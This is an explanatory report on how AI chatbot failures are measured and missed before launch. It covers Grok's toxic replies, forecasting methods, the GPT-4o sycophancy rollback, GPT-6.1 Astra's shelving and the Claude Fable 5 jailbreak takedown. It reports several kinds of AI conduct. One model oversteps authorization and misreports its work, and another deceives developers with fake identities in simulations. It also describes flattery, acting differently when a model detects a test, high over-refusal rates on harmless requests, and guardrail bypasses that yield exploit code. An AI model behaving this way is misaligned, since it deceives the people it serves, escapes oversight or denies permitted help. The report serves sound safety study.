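The best available figure for ordinary use comes from Grok's public replies on X. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 conversations from March to early October 2025, containing about 1.1 million posts by users and Grok. The researchers ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a classifier that scores text for obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09 percent of an implied total of about 400,000, and three people reviewed each flagged reply.

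Most of these replies were merely rude. Detoxify classed 150 as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insults and 36 as sexually explicit. One of the examples is a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal that Grok rewrote with swearing, in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, because a user had asked for exactly that. The reviewers found that toxicity was "rarely unprompted". Usually a user had given Grok a character to play, or had sworn at it and got the same tone back. (xAI had blamed similar mirroring for the July posts.)

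Detoxify flagged no replies as identity attacks, the category that should include antisemitic abuse. If one reply in 100,000 had been such an attack, a random sample of 400,000 replies would have had only about a 2 percent chance of containing none. Taken at face value, the result suggests a rate below one in 100,000.

But the toxicity rate can't be taken at face value, because the collection period includes the days in July when Grok praised Hitler and repeated a joke about Jewish surnames. Migliarini and colleagues call the rate a conservative lower bound because X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them, and X did remove some in July. The researchers had also deliberately reduced their sampling in July and the first week of August, so they collected less from the month of the incident. Detoxify scores a reply's wording, so it is also likely to miss what "every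 damn time" implies about a surname, since the phrase contains no slur or threat.

Other features of the data push the figure up. The sample may favor controversial threads, and the count includes swearing that users requested, which is hardly a safety failure. For serious abuse, 0.09 percent may well be too high in an ordinary week. It is probably far too low for the second week of July, because Grok's antisemitic posts came in a burst and the figure is an average over seven months.

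Grok also came last in ADL's Index, which covers some of the same months. The results are compatible because most people on X weren't asking Grok to summarize antisemitic documents, and Detoxify would not flag a polite summary that left a conspiracy theory unchallenged.

### Disputes over definitions, scorers and prompts

Many people who oppose Zionism object to any test that treats their position as a form of antisemitism. Gizmodo pointed out in its report on the Index that the two are different. ADL partly addresses this objection by scoring anti-Jewish and anti-Zionist material separately and defining the second category as antisemitism directed at Zionists. Readers who reject that category can look at the anti-Jewish scores alone. The overall ranking is less useful to them because it combines both categories with extremism, so it doesn't measure only antisemitism.

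The dispute also affects individual answers. When ADL asked in Persian whether Iran spreads antisemitism, one of Gemini's replies was that it depended on the definition, and that many observers would say Iran does under the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition. ADL cites this as an example of softened language, though some political scientists would prefer it to a plain yes. ADL acknowledges that it applied a Western framework. It had native Persian speakers review the prompts and findings, and concedes that "reasonable people will disagree" about where a cultural norm becomes a harmful trope.

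The ADL is also an advocacy group that writes the questions, sets the standard and ranks the companies. Its history with Musk could suggest bias in either direction. According to Gizmodo, he accused it of trying to kill Twitter, and it later defended him when he appeared to make Nazi-style salutes. Oren Segal, who runs the ADL's work on extremism, presents its "domain expertise" as a strength of the Index. He has a point, since a scorer who doesn't know the antisemitic tropes will miss them.

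Adding AI models as scorers doesn't make the results neutral. Researchers at the Annenberg School for Communication found that automated systems differed in what they classified as hate speech, and that two of them rated a slur as harmful even in a sentence praising the group. A better check would be to have people outside ADL score the same chats without knowing which model produced them.

The remaining complaint is that researchers get bad answers by asking strange questions. Gilson's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism*, a December 2025 article about another ADL study, of openly available models, made this point in its headline, saying it was possible "if you feed them a really elaborate prompt". ADL's *Accountability is Critical to Safer, More Responsible AI* responds that the Index used the kinds of communication that average users employ. That is true of the formats, since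 people ask for summaries every day, but less true of the subjects, because few people ask for a summary of an essay on Jewish bankers. ADL wrote the prompts for its Persian study with a user in mind who might already have encountered conspiracy theories. It doesn't claim that these prompts were typical, and it accepts that the results may not apply to neutral questions.

Such users exist, and a chatbot's answer may matter more to them than to anyone else. A test aimed at them is therefore worth running, as long as nobody quotes its failure rate as the rate for all users. GrokSet avoids that problem because ordinary users wrote its prompts, but it covers only one chatbot's public output.

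## Why does testing before launch miss what users find within hours?

Suppose that one in every 10,000 replies from a new chatbot is harmful. A developer who tries 1,000 prompts before launch has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no harmful replies (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905). If users then send a million messages on the first day, the chatbot will give about 100 harmful replies. If those messages come at a steady rate, the first harmful reply would appear after about 15 minutes on average.

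If a chatbot passes every test, the results only put an upper limit on its failure rate. By the usual rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n tests with no failures. If the failure rate is r, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. When rn is 3, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. If the rate were higher than 3/n, the developer would therefore see at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent.

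| Prompts without a failure | Highest compatible rate | Harmful replies per million messages at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Testers need 30,000 prompts to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, and a person or another model has to judge every reply. Real rates can be in this range. Researchers ran a classifier on Grok's public replies from 2025, and it flagged 0.09 percent of them. At that rate, a test of 1,000 typical posts would have had about a 41 percent chance of finding nothing.

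The arithmetic also holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of what users will send. They rarely are, because testers can only ask about subjects they have thought of. Even Google's trial of AI Overviews on real searches was unlikely to include the question about eating rocks. The tests may not be independent either. If 1,000 prompts are rewordings of the same 50 questions, testers learn much less from them than from 1,000 separate questions.

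Many test sets are deliberately harder than ordinary use, so a failure rate measured on them can be higher than users would see on the same subjects. It also doesn't cover subjects the test set leaves out. For instance, xAI's near-zero failure rate for Grok 4 came from requests that stated a criminal purpose.

Users also copy each other. Once somebody posts a shocking reply, thousands of people may try the same question, and a failure that was one in 10,000 in the morning can be far more common by evening. On X in July 2025, Grok's input also included its own earlier replies, which a set of test prompts written in advance would not contain.

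### Forecasting from near misses

Most safety tests record only whether a reply was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it gets a harmful answer. Because replies vary, a prompt that gets a refusal today has some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of getting a harmful answer tomorrow.

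A developer can calculate the probability that a model will write a particular harmful sentence, even when that probability is one in 100 million, too low to measure by running the prompt repeatedly. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the developer can see these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive word in the sentence gives the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence.

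The next step is to measure how quickly the worst prompt's chance of producing the harmful answer rises as the sample grows. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, the most dangerous 1 percent might each have at least a one in 100 million chance (10^−8) of producing it, and the most dangerous 0.1 percent at least a one in 10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent of the worst prompt therefore halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues found that such changes tend to follow a regular pattern, which extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare extremes, gives some reason to expect. If the exponent keeps halving, the developer can predict from this test, even though every reply was a refusal, that the worst prompt in 10,000 would work about one time in 100 and the worst in 100,000 about one time in ten.

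To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets, using only the ten most dangerous prompts in each, and compared the forecasts with results from the remaining prompts. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the models and sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the danger, but a simpler statistical method was too low 72 percent of the time.

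A factor of ten is a loose standard, but it may be enough for a developer who mainly needs to know whether to expect no harmful replies at launch or thousands. A more serious weakness is that the main experiments measured the probability of one sentence or one keyword, when a harmful answer can take countless forms. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated at least 100 replies to each prompt and searched them for a telltale word. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would work on more than half of attempts.

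The method Jones and colleagues used can compensate for having too few test prompts, but not for test prompts that differ from what users send. It assumes that launch-day users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and they didn't test what happens when users don't. They suggested taking test prompts from past usage or a small beta test, but acknowledged that attackers adapt to each new model. They also never forecast more than about a thousandfold increase in scale.

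Red-teaming, which Anthropic also used on Claude Fable 5 in 2026, instead searches for prompts that make the model fail. Jones and colleagues pointed out that this search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss common ones if testers try the wrong kinds of prompts.

### Replaying real conversations

A newer method addresses the choice of prompts by drawing them from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then counts the bad answers. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on real traffic to check the forecast. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example,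 the forecast might have been 15 or about 7.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the simulation with an older test, a collection of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses that collection for its safety reports and launch decisions. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 percent of the time. The older test did so 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the older test was designed to put a model under stress rather than to forecast rates, but it shows that a better score in a safety report may not mean a safer product.

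The simulation did less well against the simplest guess, that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that guess in 11 of 20 categories of misbehavior but was no better on average, partly because many of the rates had hardly moved. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. An error of that size would do more harm in a forecast of weapons advice, because calculator hacking is fairly harmless.

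Models can often detect when they are being tested, and may behave better because of it. Replaying conversations also helps with this problem. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, but it labeled conventional tests as tests almost every time.

The method still can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, by OpenAI's own estimate. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages a day would produce 5,000 harmful replies daily. Old conversations are also a poor guide to what people will try on a new model, such as asking Grok 4 its surname. A company launching its first chatbot has no conversations of its own to replay. It could use a public collection such as WildChat, but when OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from it, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

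Other researchers are working on the rarest failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists about ten recent papers that adapt rare-event statistics to language models, and notes that OpenAI's simulation loses precision where such statistics are needed most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which plain sampling would take too much computing. One technique splits a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. Suppose one reply in 100 comes near a harmful answer, one in 100 of those comes nearer still, and one in 100 of those is harmful. The overall rate is one in a million, but researchers can estimate each step from a few thousand samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes another efficient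 way to estimate the probability of harmful output, partly to guide release decisions. All of these methods still require someone to decide which kind of output to look for.

### Grok 4's missing safety report

Statistics can't explain why a developer missed a failure it never tested for, and outsiders can't tell whether it ran the test if the results stay private. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised more openness. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed commitments that included being open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

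Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results would have shown a need for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, and he described the industry a little too favorably, since Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing the accompanying reports. But nobody disputed that xAI's report was missing, and xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed.

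Dan Hendrycks, a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety who also advised xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. The model card xAI published in August includes such results, which supports his claim. But capability tests measure what a model can do, often with its safeguards removed. They don't measure whether the finished product will answer a stranger's plain question about a nerve agent. Hendrycks didn't mention tests of that kind, which mattered most that month. An anonymous tester found in two days that Grok 4 would answer such a question.

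A lawsuit has since raised the possibility that people at xAI knew its guardrails were weak. Devin Kim, a former engineer on the team that trains Grok after the base model is finished, sued the company in a California state court. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) summarizes the complaint. Kim says he warned xAI's leaders that poor safeguards could lead to discriminatory behavior and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He alleges that the company fired him shortly before he was due to present safety findings to them in September 2025. He mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, rather than Musk, for opposing safety measures and retaliating against the staff who wanted them.

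xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, had not publicly responded when Mullick reported the case on 11 June 2026. These are one side's claims in a dispute over money and a dismissal, and Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, so he has a professional interest in the subject as well. If he gave his warnings before July 2025 and they were as specific as the complaint suggests, better sampling wouldn't have helped xAI much, because it already had someone predicting both kinds of failure that users went on to find.

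### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested the ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025, but the fault was common enough for users to notice within a couple of days. The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, so it told people what they wanted to hear and even urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is a different kind of harm from weapons advice, but the case is useful because OpenAI published an unusually full account of what its tests had measured.

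The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company then put the combined model through its normal review. One set of automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do and answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had some tests for invented facts and deception, but used them mainly to track progress.

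None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company had research projects on related issues such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but these had not become part of the release process.

OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. The new model seemed to do well. But this was a poor way to detect flattery, because people tend to like being flattered. The model's training had also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so the good results partly showed that it had learned to please people. A much larger trial would have had the same flaw and made the company more confident in the model.

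OpenAI has experienced staff try each new model by hand, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh this vague unease against good numbers, and it relied on the numbers.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI watched the early reactions, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company began the rollback on Monday. It later called the release "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measurements. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back a model over its behavior even when user trials looked good.

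### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did hold a model back over its behavior. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. On 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported the decision, the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

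Testing did detect the problems with Astra, a model meant to carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorized and whether it reported truthfully on its work. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it did worse than its predecessor on both. In a statement summarized by Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, linked Astra's failure to stay within its authorization to its greater persistence in finishing tasks, which the company wanted but had to balance against unauthorized behavior.

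According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), neither The Wall Street Journal nor The Washington Post reported a new release date, and the reports do not connect the model to the recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into American and Australian government websites.

The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI, since its annual event for developers was the next day and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but argues that no private company should make such decisions alone, since another company may choose differently. The argument is strong, and the GPT-4o release supports it, because in 2025 OpenAI released that model despite doubts from its own testers.

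The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet was also not especially high. On the day of the announcement, the British government's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. Jackson reports that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks, such as creating fake identities to deceive software developers, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently in real use, but the institute still found the results concerning.

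A few hundred tasks are enough to show that one model oversteps its instructions more often than another if the rates are, say, 15 percent and 5 percent. The same number of tasks would almost certainly miss an antisemitic remark that appears once in 10,000 replies, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that OpenAI's tests would catch a failure like Grok's. OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, which suggests that it blames the later stages of training for the fault and expects to correct it there.

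## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn three days after release?

In June 2026, three months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, which people were already using, because of a US government order. Microsoft, Meta and xAI had chosen to take their chatbots offline. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got past some of Claude Fable 5's guardrails, and Amazon told the government, without any scandal over a screenshot.

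Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the public version, and its guardrails were supposed to prevent users from accessing those abilities. Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

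### From release to return

Anthropic knew at launch that Fable 5's guardrails had weaknesses. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within a few hours. After two more days of testing, it got the jailbreak to work sometimes on multi-step tasks. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies, the institute's red team lead, as calling this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reported the finding in the model card, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

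Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June to warn that people could jailbreak the models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. The White House sent a letter imposing export controls at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

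Anthropic's technical staff then met repeatedly with officials. On 26 June the government allowed some American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

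### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required a license before Anthropic could give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The letter also covered "deemed exports". Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even within the United States. The order therefore applied to foreign students in the country and to many of Anthropic's own engineers. It threatened criminal and civil penalties.

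The order took effect immediately, and blocking only foreigners would have required Anthropic to verify users' nationality in real time, which it had no reliable way to do. An email address, a payment card and a rough location don't establish citizenship. Many people also used Fable 5 through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, notes that sales platforms, programming tools and automated agents can all send requests to a model. In those cases, Anthropic may know which company is paying but not who the user is.

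Officials had asked for a general shutdown earlier on the day of the letter. The letter did not demand one, but a nationality rule had the same result because Anthropic couldn't apply it selectively.

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued three opinions, the latest in 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress would add that authority, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

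### How serious was the bypass?

Nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge had something at stake. Anthropic wanted its models back and was preparing to go public. Officials were defending the first use of this power against a company they had already quarreled with. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist.

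According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's main evidence that this was minor is its own tests of weaker models. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the answers in Amazon's report. But the tests cover only the answers the researchers happened to get, so they can't show that the same technique would have failed to extract something worse from Fable 5. Anthropic's assurance that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos is harder for outsiders to check.

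Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask. Her opinion carries some weight because she doesn't work for either side, although Anthropic chose to show her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), though most of them had presumably not read the report.

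The government's stated concern was broader than Amazon's findings. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner had breached the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when he refused. Another official complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic did know, since the model card included the British finding, but every large chatbot is released with that knowledge.

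Anthropic objected that applying this standard to everyone would halt all new releases. In April, the British institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and GPT-5.5 stayed online. In response, an official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos and so did not threaten national security. This is the government's best argument, because a broken guardrail matters more when the model can do more harm. But the argument holds only if the bypass gave access to the abilities that set Mythos apart, and the government has published no evidence that it did.

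The two sides also disagree about whether the government had approved the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic had notified the government several times without objection.

Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI, the government center that had tested DeepSeek, as the body that assesses models. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new guardrails and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, or the officials may have been worried mainly about the model's abilities, regardless of its guardrails. The second explanation would account for why the order included Mythos 5, whose users had little need for a jailbreak.

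On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this bypass was minor. The government had better grounds for wanting to know how long the other guardrails would hold.

### The safety margin

Anthropic had expected people to find small breaches and designed Fable 5's classifiers with a safety margin, so they also block many requests that are probably harmless.

As a simplified example, suppose a classifier scores the danger of each request from 0 to 100, and requests become harmful at 80. If the developer blocks everything from 80 upwards, a user who finds wording that makes any request look 10 points safer can get a harmful request of 85 through, because it will score 75. If the developer instead blocks everything from 50 upwards, the classifier still blocks that request, and the wording only lets through requests whose real score is between 50 and 60, which are mostly innocent.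 To get anything harmful, the user would need wording that lowers the score by more than 30 points. The drawback is that the classifier also refuses every undisguised request between 50 and 80.

A jailbreak may work for one kind of request but not another. Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by the behavior they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks behavior within the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous behavior just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific behavior that the guardrails are meant to prevent, which limits what an attacker can do with it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior.

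When it redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic considered every jailbreak reported so far to be minor. This is easy to accept for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but less so for the code that exploited one of them. In a follow-up post, Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, but developing exploits as high-risk work that it means to block. The exploit code therefore seems to fall in the high-risk category, even if it was too simple to give anyone a new ability.

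### What "over 99 percent" means

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and says it does so in over 99 percent of cases. If the technique still works 1 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). "Over 99 percent" could also mean 99.9 percent, which would lower that chance to about 10 percent.

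The attempts are probably not independent. A classifier that blocks a request once will usually block it again, so the remaining 1 percent may consist of a few unusual requests that nearly always get through. An attacker who finds one can reuse it, but might also try 100 versions of a different request and have them all blocked.

A request that gets past the classifier may not produce anything dangerous. The known uses of this technique produced work that weaker models can do, and Anthropic says the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. A serious attack also takes several steps. If it took five, and each had a separate one-in-100 chance of getting past the classifier, the attacker would need about 500 attempts on average. A program could easily make that many, but they would leave a conspicuous record. Anthropic stores Fable 5 users' prompts and answers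 for 30 days, partly to detect this kind of misuse.

When the classifier blocked a request, the system notified the user and passed the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own guardrails blocked the request, the patch mostly changed which model would answer. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor, and it makes the patch look more like a condition for getting Fable 5 back online than a large gain in safety.

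FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, later measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, reported that the guardrails of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. The tests covered far more than one technique, but the results appeared four weeks after the repair, so they don't establish how strong the June version was.

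### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, so one side could call it narrow while the other treated it as a national security threat. In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below.

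The level depends on four scores, for capability gain (the uplift over tools an attacker already has), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.

Suppose a jailbreak posted on a public forum makes a chatbot find a common flaw in shopping websites. It works on the first try, so it scores high for ease of weaponization. It gets the full score for discoverability because anyone can read the post, and it has some breadth because it works on thousands of sites. But free scanning software already finds the same flaw, so the capability gain is zero. The scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

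If no existing tool could find the flaw, the same jailbreak would score near the top of the scale. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell before then would have been severe, but one that revealed it today would score zero because every scanner detects the vulnerability. Developers can't lower the final level, but they can raise it if the formula seems to underestimate a danger, for example when a jailbreak has no quick fix.

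The first criterion also happens to decide Anthropic's own dispute in its favor. If weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain is zero and the bypass is CJS-0, however easy it was to use. The criterion is still sensible, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to freely available tools does little harm. But applying it requires testing those tools, and in June the tests came from Anthropic, whose model was offline. The baseline also rises whenever a developer releases a capable model with weak guardrails, so a dangerous ability can score lower over time without becoming less dangerous.

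CNAS proposed that the government, through CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity. Its criteria resemble Anthropic's but include depth, which covers whether a jailbreak works only on single questions or also during long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for depth, although the British institute needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions and two more days to make a jailbreak work on long tasks.

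Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (10 November 2026) that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, had since proposed a system for rating jailbreaks in the style of CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to Anthropic's criteria. The proposal doesn't bind the government, and a shared scale won't end arguments about individual scores. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide for themselves when to fix the problems. Gleave leads FAR.AI and has reported such findings himself, so he also has an interest in this.

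### The cost in harmless requests

The takedown cut off people who had nothing to do with hacking. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of hospitals and companies in his country had lost access overnight. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which reduced the disruption for most customers, but the partners using Mythos 5 to protect their systems lost access to that stronger model for at least two weeks.

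Fable 5's guardrails made it harder to evaluate even while it was online. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that several organizations that tried to measure its abilities in June repeatedly triggered its classifiers, which covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models.

| Tester or test | What it measured | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
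|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful work | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks carried out by the model | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93 percent when Opus 4.8 could answer the blocked questions. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, Fable 5's score fell to 56 percent and its rank to 94th. Exam questions are rarely dangerous, so most of these refusals were presumably false positives. The refusal rate would be lower in ordinary use, because people ask chatbots about email and recipes more often than about molecular biology.

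The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of the rule about storing prompts for 30 days. The foundation keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

All these measurements predate the 1 July patch, which made the classifiers stricter. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more. Programmers were among the people most affected, though those who were only fixing their own code had the least to do with Amazon's concerns.

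The block on biology was a separate decision Anthropic made before the launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at release because the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. A more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and Anthropic preferred to release the model to everyone else in the meantime. As a result, someone who wanted help understanding a blood test got an answer from a weaker model.

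In Anthropic's tests, the August update let Fable 5 answer about 85 percent of the biology requests it would previously have handed over. The newly permitted subjects include symptoms, lab results and biology lessons. If Anthropic drew the new line correctly, the original block was wrong far more often than it was right, as the company had expected when it chose such a wide margin.

Fable 5 still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to Opus 5, so Anthropic concedes that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet rely on it. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it doesn't say what share get through. Outsiders can see how much more useful the model has become, but they can't tell how much protection Anthropic gave up.

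## What do developers change afterwards, and do the fixes last?

After a public failure, developers usually make the quickest change first and more thorough ones later, if at all. In July 2025, xAI deleted posts and shut off Grok's public replies within a day, but took another six weeks to publish a framework for preventing dangerous answers. Fixes also differ in how much of the problem they solve and what new problems they cause.

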